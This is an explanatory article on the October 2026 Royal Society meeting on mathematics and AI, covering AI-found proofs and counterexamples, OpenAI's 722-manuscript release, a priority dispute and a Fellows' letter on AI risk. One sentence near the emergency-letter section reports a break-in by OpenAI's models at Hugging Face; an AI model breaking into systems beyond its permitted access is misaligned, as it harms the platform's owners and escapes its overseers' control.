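# The Royal Society's "Mathematics in the Age of AI" Meeting, October 2026

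## What was the Royal Society meeting, and what must a reader know to follow it?

"Mathematics in the Age of AI" was a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October 2026. Mathematicians came to discuss how artificial intelligence was affecting their subject, now that AI models could solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Ben Green and Jon Keating, both professors of mathematics at the University of Oxford and Fellows of the Royal Society, convened it at short notice. Keating is also a vice-president of the Society. On 6 October, the American company OpenAI had published AI-generated solutions to 377 open problems, and its competitor Anthropic had announced its own results over the summer.

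Green opened by telling the audience that there was "the potential for a golden age of mathematics" but that "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026). The "human mathematics" in the title means mathematics that people do, understand and pass on to one another.

The lecture hall was full. The Royal Society put the attendance at more than 300 "mathematicians and others", and the press accounts agree. For the online audience, ot.gr, a Greek news site retelling an article in The Guardian, gives 700, while Plus Maths gives more than 750. Either figure brings the total to over a thousand. VietNamNet's *Nước mắt nhà toán học sau 'cơn bão' lời giải từ AI*, another retelling of the Guardian article, mistakenly describes the meeting as closed, though anyone can now watch the recording.

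That openness set the London meeting apart from some other gatherings of the same months. In August, about 40 leading mathematicians met off the record at OpenAI's offices to discuss the future of the profession, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*. A week before the London meeting, Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry for two days. They split into five working groups and produced the recommendations listed in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). The London meeting was much larger than either and ended without a joint statement.

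### Who took part, and what record there is

The Royal Society published a summary note, also titled "Mathematics in the age of AI", on 16 November. Its introduction appears in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, Number 10. According to the introduction, speakers and panellists discussed the use of AI in finding and checking proofs, and the continuing importance of human understanding. They also discussed publishing, recognition, research culture and the position of early-career researchers.

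Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in using computers to check proofs, gave one of the presentations. He told the audience that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The article describes the mood as excited about the progress, a little nostalgic for the beginning of 2026, and often critical of how the companies were releasing their results.

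Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), an Argentine retelling of a story in The Observer, reports that three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, attended. It does not list the three, but it quotes one medallist, Martin Hairer, along with Keating, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College and Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute. It does not make clear which remarks they made on stage and which they made to a reporter. Neither Infobae nor Hindustan Times mentions a speaker from OpenAI or Anthropic, although both articles are largely about the AI companies. Two news stories are only weak evidence that no one from the companies spoke, and company employees may still have sat in the audience or followed online.

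The Society describes the summary note as capturing "some of the main points and observations" and a range of views, and adds that it is "not intended as a verbatim record", so its contents are selective. A sentence in the note is good evidence that a participant raised a point, but poor evidence of how many people in the room agreed. The note is also not a statement of the Society's policy. The Royal Society and National Academy of Sciences' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025), which covers an earlier event, uses nearly the same wording and states that the comments and recommendations are the speakers' own and not necessarily those of either academy. The recording is the better source for exact words and who said them.

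Press coverage of the meeting also includes later news and people who may not have attended. Keating told The Guardian that the flood of AI papers had left mathematicians feeling "almost besieged" (translated back into English from ot.gr), and the same article reported Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody at the Royal Society on 29 October knew of that proof, which Anthropic announced in November. The article also quotes Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, and Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, but neither retelling of it says they were at the meeting.

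### What the Royal Society is

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the United Kingdom's academy of sciences. Its fellows elect new fellows each year for outstanding work in science, mathematics or engineering, and use the letters FRS after their names. The Society publishes journals, funds researchers and advises government. Its influence comes from its reputation and the access that reputation brings, since it has no power to tell a university whom to hire or a company what to publish.

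On 16 September, six weeks before the meeting, 42 mathematicians among the Royal Society's fellows and foreign members wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, to express extreme concern about the pace of AI development. They called the situation an emergency and asked the Society to use its influence to convey this to government and the media (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*). Green presented the letter to other mathematicians in a guest post on the Fields medallist Terence Tao's blog, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026). He argued that mathematicians could see the speed of development more clearly than most scientists, and without relying on the companies' publicity.

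The Society does have ties to the AI industry, however. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is a fellow, and the Society's announcement of a public discussion earlier in the year, *The Future of Science with AI* (2026), lists him and Nurse on the same panel. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also remains a fellow, after the Society resisted calls from other fellows to expel him.

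### Conjectures, counterexamples and proofs

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people suspect is true but nobody has proved or disproved. One that matters to the story of 2026 comes from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found arrangements whose count grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for every positive number ε, however small, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

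A counterexample is a case that shows a general statement to be false. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. That case is a counterexample to the claim that the formula always gives a prime. Erdős's conjecture was harder to refute because it concerns only sufficiently large n, so no single arrangement of points could contradict it. Refuting it took an infinite family of arrangements, with ever more points, whose counts all reach n^(1+δ) for one fixed positive δ. An OpenAI model found such a family in May 2026, and Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) puts it first among the year's results.

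Some counterexamples are easy to check even if they were hard to find. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, and announced it in a tweet during the football World Cup final. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials, which are expressions built only from addition and multiplication, to move every point of a space to another point. According to the conjecture, if a quantity calculated from the rule, called its Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial rule must undo the first. A single rule with such a determinant refutes the conjecture if it sends two different points to the same place, because no other rule can then send them both back. A reader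 can check this with algebra, without knowing how the AI found the counterexample.

Most of the results that alarmed mathematicians are instead proofs, which are logical arguments that establish a statement in every case it covers. For example, there is a one-line proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Any odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This covers every pair of odd numbers, whereas a computer that tested a billion pairs would leave others unchecked. Research proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and an error anywhere may invalidate the whole proof. Mathematicians also build their careers on proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a profession that judges its members by which theorems (proved statements) they can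 produce, and how many.

### How mathematicians check a proof

The traditional check is peer review. A journal's editor sends a manuscript to one or more specialists, usually unpaid and anonymous, who report on whether it is correct and worth publishing. Review can catch serious errors. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a question from Nick Katz, one of the referees, exposed a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to close, with Richard Taylor's help. But review depends on scarce expert time, and Scientific American reports that editors now receive more AI-written proofs than they can vet. According to a University of Cambridge page on mathematical research, readers have also often let fluent writing guide how far they trust a result, and AI models write fluently whether or not they are right.

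The newer check uses a computer. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, and formalisation means writing a statement and its proof in such a language so that software can check every step. In Lean, the fact that two odd numbers add up to an even number is written `Odd m → Odd n → Even (m + n)`, where the arrows stand for "if … then". Lean's library defines `Odd` and `Even` exactly, and the person or AI writing the proof must supply the steps from those definitions to the conclusion. If a step does not follow by the rules of logic, Lean rejects the proof, even if the step looks obvious to a human reader. Formalisation used to be slow even for experts, but in February 2026 mathematicians working with Gauss, an AI model from the company Math, Inc., completed a formal check of the proofs for which Maryna Viazovska had won the Fields Medal in 2022, according to The Stanford Daily's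 *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Her best-known theorem gives the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight-dimensional space. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's statement, and much of the argument in London was about that.

### The models and the prizes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies often use such models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and never release some of them. OpenAI produced the October release with its most advanced models, which were closed to the public. In *The day mathematics changed*, Alain Goriely counts 722 manuscripts in the release. Outside mathematicians could read them but could not question the models that wrote them. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters,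 the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own machines.

The public took notice mainly because of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for the solution of each. For more than twenty years only one was solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. Then on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes that OpenAI's 166-page paper offered little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give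 with a discovery.

A second Millennium problem was in the news the week of the meeting. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics, and has two parts. The first is to show that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, and the second is to show that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part. The company did not release the 1,147-page proof, and left it to a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it. The people who gathered three days later therefore could not read this proof. They could read the solution to the other Millennium problem, but found it very hard to follow.

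The Fields Medal is awarded every four years to between two and four mathematicians under 40. The age limit distinguishes it from the Nobel Prize, which has no category for mathematics but which newspapers often compare it with. The medal is meant partly to encourage future work, and a medallist may have thirty years of research ahead. The three medallists who came to the Royal Society won it when the surest way for a young mathematician to build a reputation was to be the first to prove a hard theorem.

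## Why was the meeting called in such haste?

Green and Keating convened the meeting in response to what Plus Maths calls "the recent events in the world of maths". The surprises had begun in May, but the Guardian's account, as retold in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), singles out OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and its release of hundreds of papers in October.

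Two opinions, one published before the Navier–Stokes announcement and one after, suggest how quickly the situation was changing. In early August, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in Philadelphia. The reporter thought that the basic structure of the field would survive if AI stopped improving at mathematics then. On 5 October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) concluded in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians could not go on working in the old way even if progress stopped that day. A reporter and two members of MIT's mathematics department might have disagreed in any month, but Terence Tao also thought the matter was urgent. According to Math Scholar, he told New Scientist that mathematics needed to overhaul its culture and practices by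 the end of the year, and that he wished there were time to do it more slowly.

### May to August

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture limiting how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangements were square grids with a carefully chosen spacing. If adjacent points are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when one is five steps along a row or column from the other, or when it is three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point well inside the grid therefore has 12 others at distance one. That makes nearly 6n pairs, compared with almost 2n for a grid with a spacing of one unit. A spacing of 1/65 gives each inner point 36 others at that distance, but only in a much bigger grid. As the grid gets bigger, the number of pairs per point grows too slowly to break Erdős's limit, and for 80 years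 nobody found a pattern that did. The model's patterns are less symmetrical than a grid, and Math Scholar notes that the argument behind them uses advanced number theory.

Noga Alon of Princeton University called this "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes. The result was hard to dismiss because many people had tried to solve the problem, whereas plenty of open problems have had little attention.

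Mathematicians responded collectively within weeks. The Leiden Declaration of early June, summarised by the London Mathematical Society (*Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 2026), recommends that researchers disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for the correctness of their results and cite earlier work properly. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration also addresses the role of companies, but they do not have to follow its recommendations.

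During the summer, several AI models scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, a contest for school students. *A golden age of mathematics may be at hand* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that only 1 per cent of the human contestants did as well. A year earlier, two models had reached gold-medal standard. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so they are a poor guide to research, but new research results were also appearing. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, and a large advance on Hadamard matrices, which are special square tables of 1s and −1s, followed a month later.

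At the July congress, Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become far better than people at what professional mathematicians currently do. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, another new medallist, expected AI to take over technical details while mathematicians supplied the theories and ideas. Many interviewees held views close to Deng's.

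On Saturday 1 August, about a week after those interviews, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems, in areas as far apart as sphere packing in high dimensions, group theory and games played with quantum particles. One result concerns the closest vector problem, which matters to the design of codes that could withstand quantum computers. Three of the problems were Erdős's. One of these concerns a set of points in which every pair is joined by a coloured line. With two colours, six points are always enough to force a triangle with all three sides the same colour. With three colours, it takes 17. The problem is to determine how fast this number grows with the number of colours, k, and OpenAI's model proved that it eventually outgrows 2^k, 100^k and every other exponential.

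### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid with a density of 1 everywhere, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity, or internal friction. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on it: pressure, friction and any outside force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid does not compress. Friction tends to smooth a flow, but it may not always be strong enough to stop the speed at some point from becoming infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity, or blow-up.

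Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. It contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one resolves the problem. According to A and B, a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force stays smooth for ever. A concerns a fluid that fills infinite space, and B concerns one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in every direction. According to C and D, some smooth start and smooth outside force together lead to a breakdown, in infinite space for C and in the repeating setting for D. OpenAI's model proved C and D, as *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains.

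Since A and B leave out the outside force, C and D are not their exact opposites. The proof resolves the prize problem as Fefferman wrote it, but it does not settle whether a fluid with no outside force can blow up. It also has no immediate practical consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale.

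The flow in the proof begins at rest. A smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The energy of a moving fluid depends on the square of its speed, so if the core moves ten times faster, its volume has to shrink at least a hundredfold to keep its energy from growing. The speed can therefore become infinite while the total energy stays finite.

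The force is the hard part. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and then rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Usually this force also becomes infinite, and the result is uninteresting because it only shows that an infinite force produces an infinite speed. In OpenAI's solution, the terms on the right become enormous as the blow-up approaches, but they cancel so precisely that f remains smooth.

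The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most specialists were using computer simulations to search for a blow-up, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods in his 2021 dissertation that needed no computer. The pair construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a cascade that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 they had proved a blow-up with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the friction term. The remaining task was to make the total force smooth with friction present. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

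OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and wanted to see what it could do. Staff gave groups of AI agents different versions of each open Millennium problem, along with some easier problems. The agents were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents.

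The proof was ready on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. According to OpenAI, many of the 10,000 agents joined only after the Euler result, so the full group probably worked for much less than 88 hours, although some news reports say they all worked the whole time. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, the units of text that a model generates. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that these would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's prices for its best public model. Mint's estimate for all the problems the agents attempted that week is $22.5 million.

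OpenAI published the 166-page paper and the Lean code on 8 September. The code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. They had much more trouble learning from it. Gómez-Serrano said the paper was "not written for humans" and did not separate the important parts from the routine ones.

### The dispute over priority

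The rumour that prompted OpenAI to act was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had spent about a year using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to extend the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had checked it in Lean. They also believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not solved the original problem.

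The pair had meant to make the AI-written proofs readable before publishing them. When word of their progress reached OpenAI, the two brought their announcement forward to just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers and called one of them "AI slop". OpenAI made its own announcement about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster released a public statement with the results. He described calls on 6 September in which Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, told him about the company's proof and discussed how to publish it. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. When Buckmaster said he would go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

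TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both Bubeck's and Buckmaster's accounts. Bubeck says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. One option was for Buckmaster to be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had withdrawn it immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him. The accounts differ partly over the collaboration between Buckmaster and Alpöge, which Buckmaster has described as purely personal. Bubeck says the two had used internal Anthropic models and that he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Nobody independent has examined the calls and messages.

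Other researchers are more worried about whether the pair's unpublished work helped OpenAI's model. At first, Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone. But he called it "a bright red flag" that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, since he knew of almost no one else taking that route. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, he got no answer, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Later in September, he told NPR that a good deal of circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI had known more than it had said.

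OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It acknowledged their priority on the Euler equations with a force and said it would not claim the Millennium prize. At a press briefing, Bubeck said the model had solved its own version of the Euler problem by a totally different method. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

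That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had also given some of the agents Statements C and D from the start, and the wording of both includes an outside force. A strong model could have reached the same method from public sources. But OpenAI conceded in its announcement that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. The dates also allow for this, because the pair had their Euler proof nearly two weeks before training of the new model began. TNW lists what would settle the matter: which OpenAI products and plans the two used, whether the company could train on data from them, and the agents' logs.

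Neither side disputes that a rumour about two mathematicians' progress was enough to start the effort, and Altman confirmed it. Tao considered this harmful in itself. He wrote that even a rumour could now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project had reached its potential, and that mathematicians might respond by no longer sharing promising ideas. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) focused on whether researchers could safely use the companies' tools on unpublished work.

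Im (2026) explains in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that the law gives them little help if they cannot. A company writes its own terms of service, which may allow it to keep what users type. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner has kept secret, and a court might decide that typing it into a chatbot disclosed it. Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not the idea behind it, which was what mattered in this case.

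OpenAI made some concessions. It withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech that week, after researchers there objected. On 21 September it set up an independent mathematics advisory group to help review and circulate new results. In the announcement, quoted by NPR, OpenAI added that the group would not advise on how fast the company pursued such results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed a letter of protest that Fields medallists published on 11 September, and he later attended the Royal Society meeting. OpenAI's competitors also had criticisms. At a summit in Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which was looking at similar problems, said that his company preferred to work with mathematicians on understanding how an answer came about, according to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026).

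### The panel in Heidelberg

On 15 September, a week after the announcement, mathematicians argued about it at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a German conference where young researchers meet prizewinners. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who had broken the story in his newsletter, told the audience that the law did not prevent the "predatory behavior" of recent weeks. He compared it to colonial powers' seizure of territory in the nineteenth century, which had also been legal. Harris wanted regulation and suggested that, until it came, mathematicians should stop treating people who behaved destructively as members of the community in good standing. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney broadly agreed, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*.

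Tsimerman, by then at OpenAI, thought the main news was "getting buried a little bit" in the panel's discussion. An AI had solved a Millennium problem, and the public had barely registered what that implied about AI's abilities. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, called the announcement "some kind of PR". He said the Millennium problems were meant to bring new understanding to a whole range of questions, which a long machine-written proof was unlikely to do.

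OpenAI, Tsimerman's employer, had an obvious interest in shifting attention from its conduct to its achievement. But his point stands, because the model would be just as capable even if Harris were right about everything OpenAI did that week. Tsimerman had also joined OpenAI to work on safety, and he cited the model's abilities as a warning. The next day, the mathematicians who wrote to Paul Nurse, the Royal Society's president, gave a similar warning.

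### The emergency letter and the Royal Society

The letter came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that there was a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had then called for AI development to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. The signatories wrote that what they had seen in their own subject persuaded them not to dismiss such statements as hype. The number of signatories later grew from 42 to almost 200, according to Times Higher Education.

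Their argument starts from mathematics, where they are experts. They wrote that AI models now match the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, and that there is a significant chance the models will soon be superhuman. From this they inferred that the same systems are "highly likely" to be comparably strong in other technical fields, such as cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. They added that we must assume equally rapid progress in those fields, and that by the time the danger is obvious to the public, it may be too late to act.

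The first step is well supported. In four months AI had gone from one famous problem in discrete geometry to a Millennium problem, and few people are better placed than these fellows to judge how hard those were. The step to other fields is weaker, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof exactly. Hacking shares both advantages, since software can attempt an attack and detect at once whether it worked. There was also direct evidence, as Live Science had already covered a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

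A model's ability to prove theorems is poor evidence of how much it would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which requires obtaining materials and getting slow, messy experiments to succeed. Misinformation depends on how people react to it, which a tool like Lean cannot check. So "highly likely" seems fair for cybersecurity but too strong for the rest of the list. That is not a reason to reject the letter's request that the Society alert government and the media, since a government does not need to think a danger highly likely before it investigates.

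Neither Nurse nor the Society appears to have replied publicly. Green very probably signed, since he argued for the letter on Tao's blog. It is unclear whether Keating signed. He was a vice-president of the Society, to which the letter was addressed.

Both conveners' positions in the Society probably explain much of the choice of venue. They could use its lecture hall and name at short notice, without founding anything new. The letter also shows that mathematicians among the fellows already looked to the Society to reach the government on their behalf. The building also did not belong to a company whose conduct was under discussion, unlike OpenAI's offices, where some 40 mathematicians had met in August.

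However, the meeting's agenda differed from the letter's. The topics in the Society's description, which Number 10 reproduces, all concern mathematics and the people who do it, not cyberattacks, weapons or human extinction. The description is short, so speakers may still have raised these dangers. The Harvard summit a week earlier touched on AI safety. Among its main recommendations, Harvard CMSA called for lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with AI safety as one of their purposes.

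## What did OpenAI publish on 6 October 2026?

On the evening of Tuesday 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They came from the unreleased model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is dated 6 October, and reports that give 5 October are wrong. Some European accounts give 7 October, including *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku* in the Czech magazine Respekt. Time zones probably explain the difference. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the files went up on Tuesday night in America, when it was already Wednesday in Prague.

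### What the numbers count

OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, an average of nearly two manuscripts for each problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Press accounts often confuse the number of manuscripts with the number of families. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* mistakenly describes the manuscripts as "over 700 pages", although one manuscript alone has 199 pages.

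Many accounts give 377 problems instead of 372. The figure of 377 seems to come from a New York Times story, which the Czech broadcaster ČT24 retells in *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. Nobody has explained the difference. The better figure is 372, because it is OpenAI's own.

OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent, or about 100, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which examined the release four days after it appeared. The remaining 40 or so must be more limited progress. OpenAI's own wording was more careful than the headlines. It described the results as solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased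 frontier AI model*.

Each manuscript comes with citation details and a version history, according to Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). If OpenAI corrects a paper, it posts a new version and keeps the old one available. The announcement does not name any mathematician as the author of a result, though people edited at least one paper, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable.

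Counts of the Lean proofs also differ. Leech and colleagues found complete proofs for 42 per cent of the problems, or about 156, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalisations, so the lower figure may be an earlier count. On either count, most of the problems had no complete computer-checked proof that week. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have issues, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

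### How OpenAI chose the problems

The release came from a test of the model. AI companies had long measured their models on olympiad-style problems, but once the models could solve those, the scores were no longer very informative. OpenAI therefore built new test sets from unsolved research problems and gave the model about 4,000 of those problems. Staff then chose the results they considered significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

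Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 per cent, which Leech and colleagues contrast with a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. But OpenAI staff may have left out solutions they thought too minor, in which case the model solved more than 9 per cent. OpenAI has also not said which problems the model failed to solve, so mathematicians cannot tell whether it failed mostly on the deepest questions or in particular fields.

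OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the prompt included an instruction to find a full solution even if the problem was "open".

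According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs. A proof that Lean has accepted is just as correct if it took a thousand attempts, but each result would then cost much more than OpenAI says.

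### How important the results are

The magazine Respekt estimates that about a third of the results are proofs of conjectures known to mathematicians in general, another third matter within one field, and the rest are minor results or variants. This classification does not come from OpenAI.

Another measure comes from Proof Atlas, a website that lists the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The release includes apparent proofs for 90 of them, about a quarter of the 372. This figure does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, though some newspapers and columnists present it as the company's own claim. Leech and colleagues also point out that AI models drew up the ranking. The two measures agree fairly well, and even the lower one would make the release extraordinary. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge called 6 October "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history".

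Most mathematicians singled out a result about prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number x. How far the true count can stray from the prediction depends on the Riemann zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the extended function equals zero lies in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these points all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

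Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the strip, and the sliver gets thinner higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. The prediction for the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). Nobody had previously proved a limit of the form x^a for any a smaller than 1. There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the new limit on the error there is about 10^70. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10^40.

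Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved this result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving so much without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has a complete Lean version, and its formal statement is nine lines long, so readers can easily compare it with the theorem. The result was one of the few that did not come from the standard procedure, and it probably took far more than three hours of computing. Anthropic's proof of the full hypothesis superseded it in November.

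Another result settles whether a computer procedure could always determine if an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has one, because x = 3 and y = 5 work, while x² + y² = 3 has none. A computer can try every combination of fractions in turn, and it will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, so a different procedure would be needed to give the answer "no".

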